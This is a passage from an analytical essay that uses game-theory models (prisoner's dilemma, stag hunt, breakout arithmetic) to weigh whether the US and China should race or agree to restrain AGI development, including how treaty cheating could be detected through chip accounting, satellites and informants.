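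In terms of these rankings, a willing rival has the preferences of a stag hunt, and a defector has those of a prisoner's dilemma. A government with the preferences of chicken fits neither type, because it would cheat a rival that held back but give way to one that was sure to race.

To tell which game two states are playing, we need to know their payoffs, not just the subject of their dispute. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. But a country that slows down to adopt a safe practice is also declining to race, so its decision could be classed as part of either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Several researchers have tried to specify the payoffs.

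### What acceleration costs in RAND's model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. Exactly one country develops AGI first and gets *A*, while the other gets a smaller benefit, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country imposes the same cost on both, which stands for accidents, misuse and war.

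The table works through an invented case in which *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 20%.

| Outcome for one country | Payoff | If the cost is 1 | If the cost is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It accelerates alone | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − cost | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| Both keep a normal pace | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | 6 | 6 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − cost | 5 | 2 |
| The rival accelerates alone | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − cost | 2.6 | −0.4 |

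With a cost of 1 this is a prisoner's dilemma, and with a cost of 4 it is a stag hunt. The game changes from one to the other when the cost equals (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*), which is 2.4 here and is what a country gains, before the cost, by accelerating against a slower rival. The paper's title therefore describes only one of its two results. Abraham and colleagues don't estimate the cost for the real race, so a government can't use their model to determine which result applies.

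If a rival accelerates, a country's best reply is to accelerate too, however great the harm, because the rival has already imposed that harm on both countries and joining in adds nothing to it. For the same reason, Abraham and colleagues find the game of chicken unrealistic. It could arise in their model only under odd conditions, such as a country being more likely to be first if it kept a normal pace.

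*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a stronger conclusion by comparing the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. A nuclear state that waits is safe as long as its rival fears retaliation, so it should strike first only for a prize that outweighs the danger. Suppose a first strike does the attacker 1 unit of harm and has a 50% chance of disarming the enemy. If failure does a further 10 units of harm, the prize has to be worth more than 12, and if failure does 20, more than 22. In the AGI race, a state that waits is no safer, because its rival may cause the catastrophe instead, so the severity of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision.

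That is true of a defector but not of a willing rival, which would also wait if it were confident that the other side would. The conclusion that disaster can't deter anyone follows only if one country's restraint never affects the other's.

### When the countries choose more than once

Governments can revise their AI policies every year, so Abraham and colleagues also let the two countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. If both knew which round was the last, they would accelerate in it. Expecting that, they would also accelerate in the round before, and so on back to the start. If the end date is unknown, they can instead follow a strategy called a grim trigger, in which each country keeps a normal pace until the other accelerates, and then accelerates for good.

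In the example with a cost of 1, which was a prisoner's dilemma when the countries chose once, a country that cheats gets 7.4 if AGI arrives in the round when it starts cheating. If AGI doesn't arrive then, the rival accelerates too, and the cheat's expected payoff falls to 5, compared with 6 for keeping the agreement. Leaving aside what the countries earn from AI in the meantime, cheating is the better choice only if AGI has more than a 42% chance of arriving in that round.

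A round is the time it takes the rival to notice and respond, so fast detection can sustain an agreement even when the states would race if they chose only once. The agreement is weakest near the end, when AGI may be close enough to arrive before anyone notices cheating. Abraham and colleagues assume that the chance of AGI arriving is the same in every round, but acknowledge that it may change as the technology advances.

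The agreement also depends on what the states earn before AGI arrives. If AGI is unlikely in any given round, the agreement survives only if a shared normal pace earns the states more each year than a shared race. That may not be the case for countries whose AI companies earn more by releasing models faster.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also for RAND, is more pessimistic about repetition. Root starts with a single-choice prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but each side's best policy is to sabotage the other. Repeated choices make the rivalry worse, as do "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Conditions for cooperation may appear only when he adds accumulating risks, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems.

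Repetition supports an agreement if the cheated country can still punish the cheat later. If one round of cheating could produce a weapon that made punishment impossible, the grim trigger would not deter cheating.

### Whether holding back means stopping

Katzke and Futerman illustrate their trust dilemma with a table in which mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing 1. The payoffs for the two mixed outcomes seem to be swapped. As printed, a state that cooperates with a defector gets 2 and the defector gets 0, which would make cooperation the best choice whatever the rival does and contradict their definition of the dilemma. If the defector instead gets 2 and the cooperator 0, the game is a stag hunt, and a state should cooperate if it thinks the rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same.

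The sizes of these numbers are illustrative. Katzke and Futerman argue for their order, and they think even a mild preference for mutual restraint would be enough. They suggest that states use commitment devices, which penalize a state for breaking its word. A public promise is a weak one, since a state that broke it would lose only credibility. A stronger device would let one state commit to cooperating if the other did, which would give the other good reason to agree.

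*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, gives a formula for when their order holds. It responds to both Aschenbrenner and the writer Hunter Ash. Ash argues that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with, so he thinks restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%.

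In the essay's model, nothing happens if neither country builds superintelligence. If one builds it, that country either wins or loses control, and losing control is a catastrophe for both. If both race, each has an even chance of getting there first. The game is a stag hunt when the chance of losing control exceeds

value of winning ÷ (value of winning + harm of catastrophe).

If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the chance of catastrophe has to exceed 50%, which is close to Ash's figure. If catastrophe is 9 times as bad, 10% is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The author notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the chance at 10% or more. A commenter replied that winning might be worth far more to an individual leader who hoped superintelligence would spare them from ageing and death, which would raise the threshold.

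The harm of losing the race doesn't appear in the formula, because a country can't lose to a rival that holds back. Fear of losing only makes a government need more confidence that the rival will hold back. Suppose that catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good and the chance of losing control is 20%. If defeat is as bad as winning is good, a government should hold back when it thinks the rival is at least 44% likely to do so. If defeat is five times as bad, that threshold rises to 71%, but the game is still a stag hunt.

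In RAND's model, by contrast, the gap between first and second place helps decide which game the countries are playing. Somebody builds AGI even if both countries hold back, so a cautious country can still come second. Restraint in this model means slowing down, whereas in the essay it means a ban. A ban removes the fear of losing while both sides comply, but it also brings back Aschenbrenner's worry about cutting arsenals to zero.

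Another of the essay's assumptions, that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, matters even more to a government whose rival is racing. The author says in the discussion below the essay that a loser's misaligned AI might cause one too. In that case a second racer adds a second chance of catastrophe. If the two risks are independent and catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, holding back becomes the best reply to a racer once each country's chance of losing control passes about 11%. The game is then a stag hunt only between 10% and 11%. Below that range it is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a government should hold back whatever its rival does. This is the strongest version of Tegmark's "suicide race", and it depends on the losing country finishing its own system after the winner already has one.

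Babic and Wong also conclude that the two states are in a stag hunt, but for a different reason. They argue that many people can use an AI model at once, so one country's use takes nothing from another's. They think the United States and China would both gain from trade, from shared rules and from avoiding mistakes such as a war that starts because one side overestimates the other. Their argument is plausible for commercial AI. But only one side can have military superiority, and a government that could get both the trade and the superiority would be tempted to race. Babic and Wong show that cooperation has large benefits, but a stag hunt also requires those benefits to exceed what a state could gain by exploiting a cooperative rival.

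### How bad a catastrophe has to be

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race that can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending mainly on how bad it would be to lose control of AI. Two of the co-authors, Dung and Aguirre, have argued for restraint elsewhere. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, but its formulas are short enough to check.

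Each country either races or pauses. A country that wins safely gets 1, and one that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. In a catastrophe, both get −*C*. If *W* is 1, the loser gets 0, so *C* is how much worse a catastrophe is than domination by the rival, relative to how much better a safe win is.

In the game, a winner that pauses never causes a catastrophe, while a winner that races causes one 15% of the time. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of such a catastrophe.

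The chance of winning follows a logistic curve. If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

Racing against a country that pauses adds 0.15 to the racer's lead, Δ, because the racer trades safety for speed. If the two countries have equal capabilities and the uncertainty, σ, is 0.1, the racer wins about 82% of the time and the pauser wins 18%.

A country's expected payoff is its chance of winning times the value of winning, plus its chance of losing times the value of losing. Suppose that *W* is 1 and *C* is 3. Winning by racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 3, or 0.40, and losing to a racer is worth −0.45. Arithmetic on the model then gives these payoffs:

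| Your choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| Race | 0.33 | −0.03 |

The two states are playing a stag hunt. Each does better by matching its rival, whether the rival pauses or races. A government should pause if it thinks the rival is more than about 48% likely to pause.

Changing *C* changes the game. Pausing beats racing against a pauser when *C* is above

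(*W* ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−1.5)) × 0.5 − 1,

which is about 1.6. Pausing beats racing against a racer when *C* is above

(0.85*W* ÷ 0.15) × (e^(1.5) − 1) × 0.5 − 1,

which is about 8.9.

| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Best reply to a pauser | Best reply to a racer | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Race | Race | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Pause | Race | Stag hunt |
| Above 8.9 | Pause | Pause | Each pauses whatever the other does |

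Roussel and colleagues call these three worlds Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. Safe Harmony exists because a country that pauses still has some chance of winning, and if it wins there is no catastrophe. RAND's model has no such world, since one country's acceleration imposes the full cost whoever wins. Chicken can't arise in the Roussel model for any positive *C*, because whenever a country does better by racing against a rival that pauses, it also does better by racing against one that races.

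Anyone who thinks "Better dead than Red" puts *C* at zero or below on this scale, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman allow for leaders who consider domination as bad as a loss of control, which also puts *C* at zero. By these formulas, such leaders would race a pausing rival unless the racing winner met with disaster about half the time. Katzke and Futerman could defend a figure like that only by counting war and dictatorship at home along with loss of control. They count all three but give no probabilities.

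The thresholds are sensitive to the other inputs. If σ rises from 0.1 to 0.2, they fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, and a government with a *C* of 3 should pause whatever its rival does. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formula one country always wins, so σ works more like luck. When luck matters more, cutting corners on safety gives a smaller advantage. Nobody knows whether 0.1 or 0.2 is more accurate, and the choice can matter as much as a government's view of catastrophe.

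The model also makes very favorable assumptions about pausing. The pause ends in superintelligence, one of the two countries wins, and the winner is certain to keep control. If a winner that paused caused a catastrophe 5% of the time, and the speed gained by racing shrank in proportion, racing would remain the best response to a rival that pauses until *C* passed about 2.0.

### When one country is ahead

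Roussel and colleagues' fourth world, Subversion, arises only when one country is ahead of the other. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice (Δ = 0.2, σ = 0.1). If *C* is 3, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

Against the racing laggard, the leader gets 0.45 by pausing and 0.30 by racing, because its lead is long enough that it will probably still win, and do so safely, if it pauses. The laggard gets 0.15 by racing and 0.12 by pausing, because it has so little chance of winning a slow contest that a small improvement is worth the danger.

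Here the leader holds back while its rival races, but it hasn't made the mistake of misplaced trust, because racing would have left it worse off. The result is still wasteful. If both paused, the leader would get 0.88 instead of 0.45, so the laggard's decision to race lowers the leader's payoff by 0.43 and raises its own by 0.03. The leader's gain from a mutual pause would be enough to compensate the laggard many times over for stopping.

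The model doesn't include such payments, but reducing the winner's advantage has a similar effect. If the laggard could count on getting 0.3 after losing, *W* would be 0.7, and the laggard would pause too. This gives some support to Amodei's idea of sharing the benefits. The offer works in the model because the leader is pausing and the laggard is confident of its share. Amodei's 2024 plan, which involved rapid scaling, met neither condition.

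With this lead, subversion occurs only when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Below that range both countries race, and above it both pause. There is no stag hunt, because the leader's choice doesn't depend on trusting the laggard. It is hard to say whether the United States is in this position, because nobody has a reliable way to convert its lead of six or seven months into one of these probabilities.

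Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that rivals in a close race should cooperate. They compare the contest to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent ten miles away, should run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel. They also answer the objection that each step ahead in AI may be worth more than the last. If so, extra effort is worth least when the two sides are level, since each can match the other's investment.

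Roussel and colleagues, however, expect Preemption to dominate when the two countries are nearly level, because a little corner-cutting can then decide the race. Their formulas support Goldstein and Salib more than this suggests. A mutual pause becomes stable at a *C* of 1.6 in an exact tie, 2.2 if the leader would win 62% of the time, and 3.6 if it would win 88% of the time. An agreement is easiest to keep in a tie, because neither country is desperate. But the countries first have to trust each other enough to make one, since a mutual race is also stable until *C* reaches 8.9.

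### When the governments disagree about the danger

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries weigh the risks and benefits in the same way, and Roussel and colleagues treat *C* as a fact that both countries know, so neither model covers two governments that disagree about the danger.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see a loss of control as a worse outcome than they used to. They cite the 2023 call for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley summit that year. These show that concern has spread among researchers and the public, but they are weaker evidence about the people who would sign a treaty. Trump, for example, dismissed the danger as a hoax months after the paper appeared.

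If Trump meant what he said, he thinks the danger is close to zero, and his best choice is to race whatever China does. That would make the United States a defector in the strict sense, even though Trump has agreed to talks. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Xi has mentioned loss of control, though outsiders can't easily tell how much weight he gives it.

Suppose that Xi's *C* is 3, that Trump sees no danger, and that the two countries are level. Xi would prefer a mutual pause to every other outcome, but he would expect Trump to race. On the model's figures, he should race too, because racing gives him −0.03 and pausing alone gives him −0.19. American officials who saw China racing could easily conclude that it had never been willing to pause.

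## What it costs to be cheated under an agreement

The earlier examples treated misplaced trust as a single loss of 20 units. A real loss would depend on how much the cheater gained each month, how long it went unnoticed, how fast the honest side could restart, and whether the cheater's lead became permanent. Governments can roughly estimate each of these, and the terms of an agreement can change most of them.

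### Breakout arithmetic

Count progress in months of AI development at the pace before the agreement, and suppose that China cheats while the United States complies. The calculation needs five quantities:

- *L* is the American lead at signing, in months.
- *s* is the speed of the hidden Chinese project, as a fraction of the normal pace.
- *c* is the speed that the agreement allows, which is zero under a complete halt.
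- *D* is the number of months before the United States detects the cheating.
- *R* is the number of months the United States then needs to return to full speed.

Suppose also that China stops hiding once it is caught, and races at the normal pace while the United States restarts. When the United States is back at full speed, China's lead in months is

(*s* × *D*) + *R* − *c* × (*D* + *R*) − *L*.

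In a hypothetical case, the United States leads China by 6 months when both agree to a complete halt, but a hidden Chinese project runs at half the normal pace for 12 months before anyone notices. The United States then needs 6 months to restart. China gains 6 months of progress in secret and another 6 in the open while the United States restarts. After subtracting the original American lead, China is 6 months ahead. The table shows how this result changes under some different assumptions.

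| Change to the example | Result when the US is back at full speed |
|---|---|
| None | China leads by 6 months |
| Detection after 3 months | China leads by 1.5 months |
| Detection after 36 months | China leads by 18 months |
| Restart in 1 month | China leads by 1 month |
| Both sides may develop AI at a quarter of the normal pace | China leads by 1.5 months |
| Quarter pace and restart in 1 month | The US leads by about 2 months |

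A month of restarting harms the United States twice as much here as a month of undetected cheating, because a cheater that no longer has to hide can use all its chips. Proposals for agreements tend to cover detection in much more detail than restarting. A country that had switched its chips to other work might restart in weeks, but one that had scrapped them could need years to build new data centres.

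The same agreement is much riskier for China. If the United States cheated under the original assumptions, its gains would add to its existing lead and it would finish 18 months ahead. Even with a quarter pace and a one-month restart, it would finish nearly 10 months ahead. Beijing therefore has reason to want stricter inspections than Washington does, although it has usually been more reluctant to admit inspectors.

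The formula assumes that the hidden project moves at a steady speed, but the project might accelerate if AI took over much of the research. A project that started at half the normal pace and doubled its speed every six months would make about 13 months of progress in a year, instead of 6.

A covert project's starting speed is the hardest number to estimate. The AI Futures Project's Plan A assumes that such a project would have computing power equal to about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The world would have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, about half of them used for AI research, so the covert project would have about one two-hundredth as much computing power as the legal research. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised an interview about the plan, a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with legal ones.

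A project's speed doesn't fall in proportion to its chips, though. ChinaTalk's point that a lab can give up many chips and lose relatively little ground also applies to a covert lab. Such a lab could also use other people's ideas, because Plan A would have companies be open about "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model), as Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo. The plan tries to limit what a cheater could learn this way by making most progress come from adding chips, which a covert project lacks, and by holding back better algorithms. The planners are unsure how well this would work. *Additional research for Plan A* calls its model of covert projects a "best guess" and says that members of the team had different intuitions about it.

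### How far behind China is

The 6-month lead in the example is based on ChinaTalk's December 2026 estimate of six to seven months. Recorded Future, a security company, put the gap at three to six months in 2025, using test results, users' ratings and expert opinion, and thought it was shrinking. The two estimates use different methods, so they don't show that the gap has since widened. But they give little support to the idea that China was about to catch up.

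Both mostly compare models that outsiders can use. Michael Kuiken, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, said in May 2025 that he assumed China's "best is behind the curtain" (The Washington Times, 2025). American labs keep unreleased models too, so the real gap could be larger or smaller than the public one. Tests also measure how well a model writes code or answers questions, and a model that does well on them may be of little help in finding a submarine.

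A more serious problem is that these estimates describe China while it is behind and can learn from American releases. A secret Chinese project that passed the American frontier would have nobody ahead to copy, so it would probably pull away more slowly than China has been catching up.

Computing power matters more than the gap in models once both countries are racing again. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese labs, says democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power and calls it the most important ingredient of advanced AI. If the claim is right, the United States could close a gap, but slowly. If it progressed 20% faster than China after the restart, it would need 30 months to close a six-month gap.

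### How long cheating could stay hidden

If spies and inspectors have a 5% chance of noticing a hidden project in any month, it will stay hidden for 20 months on average and has a 29% chance of staying hidden for two years. With three independent ways of noticing it, each with the same 5% monthly chance, the average falls to 7 months.

The gain is smaller if a cheater can find a route that only one of these methods covers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, divides inspection into four tasks: confirming that companies ran the computations they declared, that those computations obeyed the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. A rational cheater will exploit the task that inspectors do worst, so the whole system is about as effective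 as their work on that task.

Chip accounting addresses the fourth task. Inspectors would trace advanced chips from the factory to the data centre and look for any missing ones. Baker and colleagues prefer counting chips to tracking electricity, which has many other uses, or algorithms, which take up almost no space. Counting is also easier because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). But TSMC's records will become less useful as China makes more of its own chips, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well.

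The count would also start from a poor baseline. The research group Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its central estimate exceeds the size of the covert project that Plan A assumes. Investigators can document much less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found Chinese universities and research institutions buying 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, and identified 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia from 2023 to 2025. A treaty would have to begin with an amnesty or an investigation, and neither would produce a complete list of smuggled chips.

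Some of the chips that Chinese companies use are outside China. Tencent agreed a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Such deals were legal, and many run for five to seven years. Washington tightened the rules on overseas data centres in November 2026. An inspector who counted only the chips inside China would still miss any that Chinese firms continue to rent abroad, so the countries that host these data centres would have to take part in the agreement.

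It is less clear whether a cheater could use ordinary computer chips instead. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that combining hundreds of small chips to match one H100 would be very inefficient, because the small chips would spend too much time waiting for data and have too little memory. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, warns that the best gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so an agreement might have to cover them or limit what they can do. Exempting weaker hardware would make an agreement easier to run but leave some AI work outside it.

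Satellites can also help find hidden projects, since a large data centre needs a big building, cooling equipment and a power supply. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends imagery as one "complementary layer" for checking AI agreements, but notes that some of what it shows is indeterminate. Harack and colleagues think satellites and spies can reveal the broad pattern of a country's investment in computing and power, but can't reliably show what its computers are doing.

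A cheater could also avoid building large data centres. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train a big model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors have to cover small sites too. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare. If that were still true in 2029, the remaining 1% of Plan A's 200 million H100-equivalents would be 2 million, four times the size of the assumed covert project, though spread among many owners.

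Checking the work inside a known data centre is difficult because a company won't show a rival's inspectors its model weights, which they could steal. Harack and colleagues describe a system in which equipment at the data centre produces a cryptographic commitment, a short code that ties the company to a particular set of data without revealing it. The company later sends the data to a neutral data centre that both countries built and secured together. Computers there confirm that the data match the code, run agreed tests and release only the results. The codes could come from security features that some AI chips already have, or from new devices attached to the network cables.

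Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers to be able to defeat the security features in today's chips. Inspectors could instead compare a data centre's electricity use with the work its owner declared, but small violations might fall within the margin of error. A reader of Naci's design for monitoring computers in low-trust conditions pointed out that information sent from one approved data centre to another might also be going to unmonitored machines.

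Whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage don't need new equipment, and they can expose a site that no inspector knows about. Baker and colleagues think these methods could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, but how much depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The Soviet Union kept a large biological weapons programme going for years after signing the treaty that banned it. A government may also be unable to show others its intelligence evidence without exposing the source.

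Harack and colleagues conclude that governments couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. New network devices might take only several months to design and build, while new security features would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips. Their optimism carries some weight because they assumed that algorithms would improve quickly and that states would use AI for their most secret work, but they also say that verification depends on political will. Baker and colleagues are more guarded and say that cheaters will probably be able to get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

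Research in 2026 has done little to change this. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could eventually make AI rules credible without exposing anyone's secrets. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, reviews each of the UN nuclear inspectors' methods as a possible model for AI. A government that signed an agreement now would therefore rely mainly on satellite images, informants and an incomplete count of chips. It would be prudent to plan for cheating that goes undetected for a year or more.

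### Whether the cheater's lead would last

Aschenbrenner fears that a rival's win could bring permanent authoritarian rule, while others think the rival's advantage would not last. Anthropic says democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI. This is a milder claim than Aschenbrenner's, since rules and norms can change again later.

Recorded Future judged that the spread of AI through an economy will very likely matter more than invention in deciding which country gains most from AI economically and geopolitically. It couldn't say which country was ahead in adoption, though patents suggested that China led in many industries. If this is right, a country that got the best model by cheating on an agreement would gain little until its factories, offices and army learned to use it well, which would take time.

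Leads in AI have also been hard to keep because rivals can distil or steal models. Lawfare describes American and Chinese companies renting space in the same data centres, where an attacker could walk in and plant a device. The United States could copy a Chinese system in the same ways if it could get access to one.

But most of the evidence for leakage comes from commercial models, which companies want the public to use. A government's secret system would have no customers whose access a rival could exploit. The government might also use its lead to sabotage anyone trying to catch up. Leakage therefore protects the honest side only if it happens before the cheater can do something irreversible.

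How much a state loses by being cheated depends on how quickly the cheater can turn a better AI system into military power. The 6-month Chinese lead in the example is shorter than the one to three years that Aschenbrenner considers decisive, but it might be enough if AI systems were improving themselves quickly. A state that wanted to disarm a nuclear power would also need many weapons, and factories and weapons tests are easier to see than software. The honest side would therefore have a second chance to notice the cheating, unless the decisive weapon were a cyberattack.

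Only the additional harm that racing would have prevented counts as harm from being cheated. A Chinese superintelligence could help the Communist Party control its own citizens permanently, even if the United States caught up soon afterwards. That would be terrible, but it could happen just as easily if both countries raced and China came second, so it doesn't count.

To see how much permanence matters, suppose that, compared with racing, a permanent Chinese victory is a loss of 100 units and a temporary Chinese lead is a loss of 2. If *q* is the chance that the cheater's lead becomes permanent, the expected loss from being cheated is 100*q* + 2(1 − *q*). In the table, the loss from needless racing is 10 units, as in an earlier example.

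| Chance that the lead becomes permanent | Expected loss from being cheated | Break-even trust |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 41% |
| 18% | About 20 | About 67% |
| 50% | 51 | 84% |

The earlier figure of 20 units therefore amounts to assuming that about one betrayal in five or six is permanent. Someone who expects AI to improve itself rapidly could reasonably choose a much higher share, while someone who expects slow adoption and constant copying could choose 5%. At 5%, one should accept an agreement even with a rival that is more likely than not to be a defector.

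### Terms that reduce the loss

An agreement can limit the damage from cheating even if its inspectors are slow. One way is to cap the pace of development instead of stopping it, as Plan A does. If the legal pace is faster than a hidden project could manage, a cheater can gain only by openly breaking the cap while the other side returns to full speed. If the cap were a quarter of the normal pace and the United States took 6 months to do so, China would gain 4.5 months of progress on it, less than the American lead of 6 months. The drawback is that dangerous systems keep getting closer, since ten years under that cap would still bring two and a half years of normal progress.

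The size of a cheater's lead also depends on the form of the cap. A speed limit preserves the leader's advantage, while a ceiling on capability lets the follower catch up legally and then wait at the same level. Under a ceiling, the United States would lose its 6-month lead. In the original example, a cheating China would then finish 12 months ahead instead of 6, and a cheating United States would finish 12 months ahead instead of 18. China might well insist on a ceiling for this reason, and Washington would have to decide whether an agreement was worth the additional risk.

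Countries could restart faster if they kept their chips and research staff and used them for permitted work, such as running existing models for customers. Destroying most chips would give more time if everybody obeyed the rule, but it would also make a hidden stock of 100,000 chips far more valuable. A government needs working data centres to break out of the agreement, so preserving capacity is safer if inspectors are on site. Plan A's arrangement for disabling a violator's new computers would also slow the breakout.

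A snap-back clause, which automatically releases one side from its obligations if the other commits a specified violation, can speed up the decision to restart. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar mechanism for restoring UN sanctions. Without such a clause, a government might spend months arguing with allies, companies and its own legislature over whether the evidence was good enough, and those months count towards *R*.

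A quick trigger is dangerous because a false alarm would start both sides racing. Another of Naci's readers doubted that anyone could build a system to determine who was responsible for a suspicious event. Baker and colleagues would deal with ambiguous evidence in stages. Before anyone imposed a penalty, inspectors might ask for an explanation, then investigate a particular site, and then demand that the owner temporarily shut down some of its computers. Meanwhile, the honest side could prepare its own restart, which would shorten *R* without ending the agreement.

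These terms might also discourage cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online essay on monitoring AI agreements, borrows a result from cryptography about opponents who need to stay hidden. Such opponents have reason not to cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. If a government expected to gain 20 units and had a 50% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed 40. A faster restart or a higher cap reduces the gain, so a smaller penalty is enough. No penalty will deter a government that expects to secure a permanent lead before anyone can punish it.

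## What it costs to race a rival that would have agreed

Earlier examples assigned needless racing a loss of 1, 10 or 40 units without explaining where the loss came from. Some of it is money, which matters least because companies can find other uses for a data centre built too early. The rest is harder to measure. A race leaves less time for safety work, raises the risk of a crisis or an attack, can lead a willing rival to race too, and makes an agreement harder to reach later. Those who favour racing consider misplaced trust the worse mistake mainly because they think it is permanent, so it matters whether a government could undo the harms of racing after discovering that it had misjudged its rival.

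### Safety work that nobody has time for

A country that stops racing early enough can still do much of the safety work it skipped, because its researchers can go back and study the earlier models. The loss becomes permanent if someone builds an uncontrollable system before the researchers catch up.

On the earlier scale, a permanent Chinese victory does 100 units of harm. If loss of control would be equally bad, each percentage point that racing adds to its probability adds 1 unit of expected harm. A figure of 10 units from this source alone therefore means that racing makes loss of control 10 points more likely than an agreement would. If racing adds only 2 points, the expected harm is 2 units, or 10 if losing control would be five times as bad as losing to China.

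Racing also hinders joint safety research, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and some of this harm has already happened. Washington put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed lab, on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to listed organisations. The international network of government AI safety institutes doesn't include Chinese institutions. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the researcher Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that both decisions hurt the prospects for cooperation. Governments could reverse them quickly, but they can't recover the lost years of shared work. Foreign researchers would have a Chinese organisation to work with, because China launched its own counterpart to the safety institutes in February 2025. Its first framework called for international cooperation to prevent "substantial AI risks".

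### Who would attack whom

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, examines whether AGI could tempt states to launch one. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, lists the four variables in the paper's framework: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway.

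Racing affects the first and last of these most directly. It speeds up a shift in power, and a government that hears constant talk of beating it has more reason to think conflict is inevitable. The other two depend largely on how easy data centres are to destroy. Burdette and Demelash would disperse and harden them, as would the planners of AGI Rideout, and a country can do that whether or not it races.

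After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash concluded that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the published version, repeats both findings. Katzke and Futerman worry more that a losing China would strike before the United States could finish. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the greater danger comes after an American victory, when American leaders would be under the most pressure to attack and their target might be a China that had only been trying to catch up.

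Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect more trouble because they think rivals would respond to any bid for dominance with sabotage. Much of this disagreement is about what leaders will believe. Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever builds it first. Racers make these same assumptions, so this view supports Katzke and Futerman.

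Nobody can undo a war between nuclear powers, so even a small increase in its probability matters. If racing adds one percentage point to the chance of such a war, and the war would be as bad as permanent defeat, the expected loss is 1 unit, the same as the total loss from needless racing in the racers' original example. A race could also make an ordinary crisis worse without anyone planning an attack. Rendall and colleagues note that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems.

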